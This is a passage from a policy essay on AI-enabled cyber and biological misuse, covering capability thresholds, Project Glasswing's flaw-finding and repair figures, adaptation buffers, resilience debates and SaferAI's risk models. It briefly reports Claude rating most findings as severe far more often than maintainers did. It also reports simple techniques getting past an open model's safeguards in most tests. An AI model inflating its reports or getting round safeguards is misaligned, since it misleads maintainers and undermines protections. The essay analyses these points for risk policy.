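Garfinkel and Dafoe's result also depends on defenders making the investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that lag behind in security, points out that attackers gain from almost any investment if their victims make none.

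### What a threshold test leaves out

A capability test measures what a model can do against a fixed target on a certain date. Google DeepMind's definition of a capability threshold in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accounts for the attacker's existing tools, but not for how the victim might use the same model.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench would be the same even if every computer already had fixes for the flaws in the test. OpenAI's Critical level takes better account of defenders because it refers to well-protected systems, and the standard of protection rises as defenders improve. But a result against this year's browser may not hold for next year's.

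The ability to find software flaws is an extreme case of dual use, since attackers and defenders both start by searching for them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150. If criminals had used the model first, they might have found and exploited those flaws before Mozilla fixed them, yet the model's score on a capability test would have been the same.

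Software is a fairly favourable case for defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Swire, who argues that public knowledge of code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers change the code when they learn of them. An army gains much less by publishing a map of its landmines. But Swire's argument assumes that somebody has time to change the code.

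### Whether to count defensive uses

Researchers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) have not settled how much a model's help to defenders should count in its favor. The question didn't matter while developers could argue that their models were too weak to help attackers much. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out this kind of argument, called an inability argument, for hacking. But once a model can break into well-protected systems, its help to defenders may be a large part of the case for releasing it.

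*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes examining both a system's capacity to cause harm and its capacity to reduce it, but finds the overall balance unclear and often contentious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats the balance as unresolved, and warns that tools built for defence may speed up attacks.

A company can leave defensive uses out of the threshold and consider them later, when it decides on safeguards and access, as in Google DeepMind's definition. This keeps the threshold fairly easy to test, and the company can't declare a dangerous model harmless by pointing to defences that nobody has built yet. But it also makes the threshold a less accurate measure of actual danger.

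A developer could also set the threshold in terms of expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes this for misuse, using models that separate the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds. The developer could then subtract the harm that its AI helps defenders prevent, although prevented attacks are hard to count because they never happen.

Subtracting the help a model gives defenders from the help it gives attackers can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose half of all small firms run outdated software, and attackers succeed 10% of the time against those firms and never against the others. An attack on a firm chosen at random has a 5% chance of success. A new model doubles attackers' success rate against outdated software to 20%, but also helps so many firms update that only a fifth remain outdated. The average chance falls to 4%, yet an attack on a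 firm that failed to update is twice as likely to succeed as before. Attackers who search for outdated software will find those firms, so the average doesn't describe the attacks that take place.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that deciding whether attackers or defenders have the advantage is probably not very useful, because the aim is to shift the balance towards defence either way. A developer can do this by keeping its capability threshold and giving defenders the model first.

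The first answer seems best for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, because any benefit to defenders at that point depends on work that other people haven't done yet. Giving defenders early access is a sensible next step, but its value depends on what they manage to fix.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a large-scale trial of early access that gave selected organisations Mythos Preview before any public release. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

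By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. The model also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. A small firm could therefore benefit without joining, but only if it used the fixed software and kept it up to date.

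Anthropic widened access again in August, mostly without letting new users talk to the model directly. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in the background and return only a suggested repair or a security alert. Customers can't ask these tools to write an attack. The company also offered $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* (Todd, 2026) reports that in October the company combined Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into three tiers of access.

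Outsiders can follow only part of this work because companies often fix their own products without announcing it. The public figures cover open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2 on its dashboard.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
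| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired, with the fix released | 629 |

Not every flaw went through every stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request, so these reports may include false alarms. It had not yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity. Even so, maintainers had released fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

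### VulnCheck's figures

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a less flattering account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 93,450 CVEs, the entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws, between the start of 2026 and November 9, and could attribute only 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by November 18.

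*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the entries in Anthropic's ledger, a public list that tracks individual findings. Of the 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Only 217 of the remaining 5,276 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that were not yet marked as fixed, and had not yet reported the other 193.

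According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, Anthropic's count of 629 fixes includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The lower count of 217 includes only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger.

The choice of count matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck found that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since early September. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws at that time, so by Anthropic's broader count, repairs rose by about half in two months. Discovery is far ahead of repair, as VulnCheck says, but its figure for recent progress is probably much too low. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

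VulnCheck also looked for signs that attackers had used the flaws, and found evidence for only two of the 442 credited to Anthropic. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July, VulnCheck had put the share at about 1% for flaws discovered with AI in general. VulnCheck takes the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

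That may be partly true, but few flaws would also have been exploited if defenders had found them first. Flaws that attackers found and kept secret wouldn't appear in the count. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many of the 442 flaws attackers would have found and used if Anthropic had not reported them.

The number of attacks can also grow while attackers exploit only a small percentage of disclosed flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about two-thirds more per month. Over the same eight months, monthly disclosures of all flaws doubled to 10,740.

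### Why repair lags behind discovery

A company can find more flaws by running more copies of a model, but each repair still needs somebody who understands the program. That person has to reproduce the problem, decide how serious it is, check whether others have reported it, write a fix, and make sure the fix doesn't break anything. Users then have to install the fix. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

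Mistaken or exaggerated reports add to maintainers' work. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic. They had rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and were still assessing nine, according to VulnCheck. Garrity, who writes for VulnCheck, found in September that among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severe. If a model rates almost every finding as severe, maintainers can't easily tell which to fix first.

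AI can also write fixes, but they need careful review before release. In Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, researchers at the password company 1Password asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to repair six serious and complex flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some fixes passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Simpler flaws may be easier to repair, so the result doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI.

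Companies can fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects can. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests repairs, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, with a weaker model than Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, they were faster largely because they could repair their own software without going through volunteers. The delay in open-source software therefore comes partly from a shortage of paid staff rather than from a limit of the technology.

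Delay is risky because other people can find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had repaired a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Those finders were defenders, but an attacker with a similar tool could have found the flaws too.

A software fix protects users who install it promptly but can briefly endanger those who haven't, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong. Google's analysts think attackers may now find it easier to automate this comparison with AI than to discover new flaws. The analysts attribute the growth in exploitation in 2026 to the rapid use of high-risk flaws, not to a surge in previously unknown ones.

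The organisations most exposed are therefore much the same ones that worried Brundage and colleagues. A small firm may have no one to install updates, while a hospital or factory may be unable to turn off a machine for long enough to update it. Others depend on products that their makers no longer fix. Strong defences elsewhere can also make things worse for these organisations. The hacker in the Amazon case gave up on strong networks and moved to weaker ones, so some attacks that one firm avoids may fall on another.

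Faster repair wouldn't have stopped that hacker, who got in through a weak password. Anthropic's advice to network defenders includes second login checks, secure default settings and good activity logs. These all help even when a fix arrives late. A supplier can turn on many of them for all its customers at once, which makes them the kind of cheap, general defence that Brundage and colleagues hoped for.

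### Biology is slower

A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days. Vaccine developers have to design a product, test it in people, manufacture it and deliver it to each person. They also have to guess which disease to prepare for, whereas programmers can search the code for flaws. The shift towards defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe is therefore harder to count on with disease. In the simple model above, defenders eventually win because they have a fixed list of flaws to repair, but there is no such list of the diseases that somebody might create.

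A better AI model doesn't necessarily help defenders. In an example from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), somebody designs a toxic agent with a fairly good protein-prediction model, and defenders with a much better model may still be unable to find a cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

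Some biological defences can improve more quickly than others. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, which could stop an attacker before the laboratory work begins. Screening works only if most suppliers take part, but it can help defend against many diseases without a separate treatment for each.

### When developers can reasonably ignore defenders

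A test on targets that don't change overstates the lasting risk when defenders have the same model, own the systems they protect and can patch them quickly. Firefox comes close to this. If an AI developer tests a model on an old version of the browser and finds hundreds of flaws, it learns that the model is powerful, but not that attackers could still exploit such flaws against a user with the latest version. The developer could correct for this by repeating the test on updated software after defenders have had time to fix the flaws.

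Before release, however, ignoring defenders is usually a reasonable precaution. The repairs don't exist yet, and a developer that counts on them is relying on other people, many of them unpaid, to make them. Seven months after Glasswing launched, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no released fix. The precaution is even more reasonable for biological weapons, where defences take years and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

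Safeguards on a strong hacking model are less reasonable when they also keep it from defenders. Tools that return only a repair or an alert are a good compromise, because they give defenders much of the benefit without giving attackers the model itself.

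## How society limits the damage

Some attacks will succeed no matter how well potential targets protect themselves. The harm depends on how soon someone notices, how far the damage spreads, and how quickly people can recover. It also depends on how much time people had to prepare before attackers got the capability.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reducing harm from AI. Governments and companies can change what AI systems can do or who has access to them, which is the main concern of frontier AI frameworks. They can also adapt, by reducing the expected harm from a capability that people already have. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate. The paper cites an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

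### One attack, from use to impact

Bernardi and colleagues describe a five-step causal chain. A developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, and someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. If the first part of that person's plan succeeds, the result is the *initial harm*, and the damage that follows is the *impact*. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps. In their running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear phishing messages, perhaps targeting an arms manufacturer.

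| Step | What happens | What could prevent or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal sends tailored messages to the company's staff | *Avoid*: the company makes staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | The criminal gets into sensitive files | *Defend*: the company trains staff, flags suspicious emails, and lets only a few people open the files, with a colleague's approval |
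| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | *Remedy*: the company keeps false documents among the real ones, and the government gives experts less reason to work for the foreign state |

In the four-factor identity, avoidance mostly reduces the share of potential attackers who make an attempt, defence reduces the chance of success, and a remedy reduces the damage.

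A remedy takes effect late in the chain, but somebody usually has to arrange it early. For example, a company must plant false documents before a thief arrives. Punishment reverses this order, since courts impose it after a crime but it mainly influences people still deciding whether to commit one.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as a starting point for planning and don't claim any of them works well. Some have obvious drawbacks. False documents, for example, could mislead the company's own engineers.

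### Detection, containment and recovery

Bernardi and colleagues also consider a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Several of their measures stop one failure from causing others. A hospital with its own generators can keep treating patients during a blackout, and operators can switch to duplicate systems if the main ones fail. Cities can rehearse restarting the grid. Companies that share information about attacks can help others block the same method. Compensation spreads the loss so that no single victim bears all of it, though it doesn't repair the damage.

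Early detection matters most when the damage grows by itself, as with a disease or a self-copying computer program. Suppose an outbreak starts with ten infected people and the number doubles every week. Doctors would face 10,240 cases if they recognised it after ten weeks, but only 640 if they recognised it after six. Recognising it four weeks earlier means 16 times fewer cases, even with the same disease, attacker and AI model.

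Recovery also needs enough people to do the work. The specialist firms that turned away hacked companies in October 2026 knew how to help but were too busy. So if AI lets attackers strike many targets at once, each attack can do more damage, and a recovery plan that assumes one emergency at a time may fail.

Political harm is especially hard to detect and undo. Bernardi and colleagues count voters' false beliefs as the initial harm of AI-made election propaganda, and no one can observe those beliefs directly. Governments can investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun an election, as Malawi and Serbia have done. But widespread awareness of fakes also does damage, because politicians can dismiss genuine evidence against them as AI-generated. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it pointed to society-level solutions, which someone still has to carry out.

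### How dangerous capabilities spread

Society gets time to prepare because a few rich developers usually reach a new capability first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains why others soon catch up. A model's performance depends on how much computing its developer can buy and how efficiently the training method uses it. As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*). Each developer also gets better performance for the same money (the *performance effect*), so the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead and encounter new dangers first.

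The cost of reaching a given capability can fall quickly. The computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computing needed for one image recognition task about every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of a fixed result by a factor of about 13 after two years and 160 after four. Actual costs fell by a similar amount, with the cost of training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy dropping from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. At the same rates, a dangerous capability that first cost $100 million would cost about $8 million after two years and $620,000 after four, though costs for language models may fall at a different rate.

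A capability spreads faster when a developer releases a model's weights, because everyone else gets it without paying for training, and nobody can undo the release.

### Thresholds as warnings

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a capability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widespread. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

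Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, responds to a proposal to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards. Toner argues that such controls can work for the most advanced models, since only a few organisations can build them at any time, but work badly for a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, because models with that ability keep getting cheaper to build. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

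Under this idea, capability thresholds also help society prepare. When a company announces that a model has crossed one, it warns everyone else that similar models with weaker safeguards may follow. Toner thinks companies have already given this warning about help with known biological threats, and that the buffer has begun.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, as they already do by keeping their best models' weights private. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, and Toner considers uplift trials useful for this. A company that withholds worrying test results shortens the buffer for everyone else.

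### How long the buffer lasts

For hacking, recent tests suggest a buffer of roughly four to seven months before open models match closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and several longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag as the difference in release dates between an open model and a closed one that did about as well. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison using a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI.

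Other comparisons cover more general abilities. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had an equal or better overall score to the day an open model's weights became public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

| Source | Ability and models compared | Lag |
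|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two open models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Overall ability, several major models since 2024 | About 2 to 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |

The lag in hacking may be shrinking, as AISI found, but Barry's result for the newer GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's latest range, so the trend isn't clear. The lag in overall ability varies a lot. It was 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good private models earlier. If they shared those models with defenders, the defenders had more time to prepare than these lags.

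Defenders have already lost most of the head start they got from early access to one advanced model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it first to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that about five months later, anyone could get GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyber capabilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The two models may not be equally capable, however. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165 on Epoch AI's hacking index, and caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

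OpenAI's Astra, which reached the company's highest hacking level, went on sale on September 3, 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, one of similar ability could appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough, because AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the sudden gains that closed models have made since April 2026.

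The cost of running AI models will probably not give defenders much more time. Toner thinks a capability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful home computer a couple of years later, but attackers can rent computers in the meantime. At list prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

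There is much less evidence for biology, and AISI explicitly limits its conclusions to hacking. A buffer of a few months would be too short to develop and manufacture a vaccine, though it might be long enough to give laboratories better instructions for recognising an unusual disease.

### When preparation takes longer than the buffer

A short buffer can be expensive. In the invented example of small firms, better defences and faster recovery cut expected harm from $60 million a year to $12 million, so each month of exposure without them adds an average of $4 million. If these measures take 12 months to put in place and the buffer lasts five, society is exposed for seven months, which adds $28 million. A warning that comes two months late adds another $8 million.

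Buffers can also overlap. If a new dangerous capability appears every four months and each takes a year to prepare for, society has to prepare for three at once. Toner thinks the strategy could fail then, especially if economic or political turmoil came at the same time. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes an already public model much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

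In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) doubt that developers can prevent most misuse by changing their models. They point out that a phishing email can look exactly like a normal one. It might tell an employee about a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The attachment makes the email malicious, but the model that wrote the email has no access to it, so the model would have to refuse to write emails in order to refuse every phishing request.

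Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology and propaganda. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions, and a propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and then add misleading context. Refusing more of these requests would hinder attackers but also fail more honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be where attackers use the model's output, for example in email filters and on social media sites. They allow a few exceptions, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever the user intends.

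They still want experts to test models for dangerous abilities, but as an early warning for people who build defences. They would have outsiders lead this work because a developer has a reason to avoid such testing. If it built the best possible hacking system from its own model, it might have to admit that it was selling something dangerous it could not fix.

The argument about missing context is weaker now than it was in 2024. When a model carries out a whole break-in by itself, it has access to the network it is attacking, which provides many more clues than a request for one email. But attackers can still divide their work into innocent-looking pieces, as some did in Anthropic's 2026 cases. The cases involving scientists also show that even thousands of messages may reveal little about a user's purpose.

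In *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made resilience their general approach to catastrophic risks. They defend it further in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They use *resilience* to mean both measures that prevent attacks and measures that help people recover. They argue that limits on access can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, which is consistent with the evidence on open-weight models. A government that wanted a longer delay would need increasingly intrusive powers, such as licensing models and restricting the publication of weights.

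Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. Automated programs have long searched for software flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools became a normal part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in cybersecurity were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

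### Replies to the argument

The most serious objection is that some harm is permanent. A bank can refund a customer and a city can restart its power grid, but no remedy helps people who have died, which is why OpenAI singles out irremediable harm in its criteria. Bernardi and colleagues accept that fast technological change could cause irreversible damage before society adapts. This is a strong objection to relying on recovery, but it doesn't apply to measures that prevent harm. Kapoor and Narayanan also propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which could stop a biological attack before anyone is infected.

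Slow preparation hinders every kind of adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures to reduce the harm from smoking came decades after people widely understood it. New defences for hospitals and power grids need money, staff and agreement among many organisations, and most of these take longer than seven months to secure.

Developers can act sooner, since a company can add a filter before it releases a model without waiting for a legislature or thousands of hospitals to act. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect limits on access to some capabilities to become increasingly necessary. Anderljung, who is also one of Bernardi's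 co-authors, sees no conflict between restricting a capability and preparing for its spread.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well. Toner supports similar delays. All three disagree with advocates of strict control mainly about how long governments should keep restricting a capability and how much freedom is worth giving up to do so. The case for restricting a capability for months seems strong, provided people use the time to prepare.

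Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience moves much of the cost from AI companies to everyone else, including people who never use AI. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that cost, but see no legal way to make them pay.

### What governments and developers have done

The expert-written *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as part of managing AI risk, because safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) calls for resilience to be at the core of national AI strategy. Jackson argues that a country's gain from AI depends on how much benefit is left after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. Neither document commits any government to act.

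Governments have made the most progress on warnings. AISI measures how closely open models follow closed ones. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. Defenders can use such tests to judge how urgent the danger is while they still have time to act.

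For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to write recommendations for detecting such threats early and responding to them, and to share them with policymakers. These recommendations could help even if an attacker used a rival's model or no AI at all. Anthropic's summary of the plan gives no date, and much of the material would probably be too sensitive to publish, so outsiders may not be able to tell when the company has shared the recommendations.

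OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. It asks governments to require better security from AI developers, model hosting services, and users. It also lists underfunded recovery as an old problem that needs attention. In biology, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* names a bipartisan biosecurity bill that two US senators introduced in February 2026 as the most significant policy development.

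| Measure | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI's tests of open-weight models | Warning | Carried out |
| Project Glasswing's early access | Defence | Under way |
| US research agencies' investment in protecting infrastructure from AI-assisted hacking | Defence | Under way by 2024 |
| Anthropic's recommendations on new weapons | Detection and response | Planned |
| OpenAI's requests to governments | Defence and recovery | Proposed |
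| The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Biosecurity | Introduced in the US Senate |

Of these measures, only the tests that serve as warnings have already taken place. Work on defence is under way, and help with recovery has only been proposed. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They explain, plausibly, that a president can restrict a few AI companies by order, but resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and local organisations. Hospitals' generators, vaccine factories and insurance exist for other reasons but already provide some capacity to recover. Governments can expand this capacity without knowing which model an attacker will use.

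## Risk models that put attackers and capabilities together

Capability thresholds assume a willing attacker and leave out most of what targets and the rest of society do in response. Several research groups and at least one developer now try to estimate these factors together with what a model can do.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, led the work on the nine cyberattack risk models that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025. Each model uses a score on a hacking benchmark to estimate yearly economic damage.

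### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues first built scenarios by combining types of actor, target and attack. They favoured attacks that have been common, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to change much with AI. The nine remaining scenarios range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. In two pairs of scenarios, only the size of the target differs, to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims.

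Next, they divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods that lists 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or stealing data. They included a tactic only if failing at it would make the attack fail. An attack in the model succeeds only if every step does, so the model leaves out partial successes such as stealing half the files.

The third step was to estimate the harm without AI. The data came from police, government agencies, security companies and case studies, and an expert reviewed each model. Much of the data dates from before attackers used AI widely, which makes it suitable for a baseline but slightly old.

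To measure what an AI system can do, they then looked at about two dozen hacking benchmarks and chose two, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. They used the hardest task a system can solve as the measure of its overall ability. For Cybench, they judged difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had language models rank its tasks in four ways and asked an expert to check part of the combined ranking.

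Benchmarks don't measure how many more firms an attacker could rob with AI, so the fifth step relied on judgement. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. They gave a range with each estimate, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. To cover more scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

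Finally, a computer combined the estimates by picking a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges, calculating the yearly damage, and repeating this many times. The pooled results for all the experts show how widely the yearly damage could vary. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the general method.

### A ransomware attack on a small firm

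One of the nine scenarios is the ransomware attack on a small enterprise by moderately skilled criminals. The numbers below are invented and the steps simplified, but the calculation follows the same pattern.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
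| Chance of then gaining control of it | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of then stealing and locking the files | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Chance that all three steps succeed | 6% | 12% | 2 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected yearly harm | $24m | $108m | 4.5 |

Each change is modest, and no single step becomes even 1.5 times as likely to succeed, but expected harm rises 4.5-fold. An assessor who tested the AI system on one step at a time could easily conclude that the system made little difference.

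In the published models, the AI systems of the time increased the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks increased it significantly further. All four factors contributed, and none was the most important in every scenario. AI also did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, which is a difficulty for frameworks whose thresholds mostly concern novices.

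Murray and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the count of seven out of nine doesn't mean that AI helps with seven-ninths of all cyberattacks.

The nine human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Capability tests also leave out those three factors, so there is less evidence to base estimates on. The language models' estimates were similar to the humans' for probabilities but often much lower for the other factors. If the humans were right, scenarios that relied on the language models probably understate the risk.

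The risk models also assume that attackers can fully use the AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have got past its safeguards or because they have modified an open model. The risk models therefore can't show how much a developer's filters reduce the harm without another step.

### Costs and threat profiles

A hacker who can already carry out an attack may still benefit from AI because it reduces the resources the attack takes. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for the phases of an attack where this would matter most. It divides a set of representative attacks into phases and identifies the bottlenecks using reconstructions of real break-ins by Google's security firm Mandiant, along with experts' estimates of the relative resources each phase took in past cases.

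Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $60,000 is spent on one difficult phase and $10,000 on each of four easier ones. An AI system that halves the cost of an easier phase saves the attacker $5,000, while one that halves the cost of the difficult phase saves $30,000. The second system might be more dangerous even if it gets a lower average score on a test that covers all five phases equally.

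Making attacks cheaper mainly affects how many people attempt them and which victims are worth attacking. SaferAI asks experts to estimate those effects, whereas Google DeepMind's framework uses the bottlenecks to decide which abilities to test and which defences to strengthen. The framework doesn't estimate total harm, so it needs fewer guesses, but it leaves open how many more attacks a saving of $30,000 would lead to, which could be ten or a thousand.

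Draft US guidance brings attackers back in a simpler way. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) recommends that developers write threat profiles describing who might misuse a model and for what harmful task. This voluntary guidance came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on this second draft until March 15, 2025.

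A threat profile requires no probabilities, so a small developer could write one in an afternoon. It also helps a reader notice when a test doesn't fit the threat. If the profile describes a novice working for months, for example, an hour-long quiz for experts is poor evidence. But a list of profiles doesn't show whether one threat is a hundred times more likely than another.

### Two estimates of biological risk

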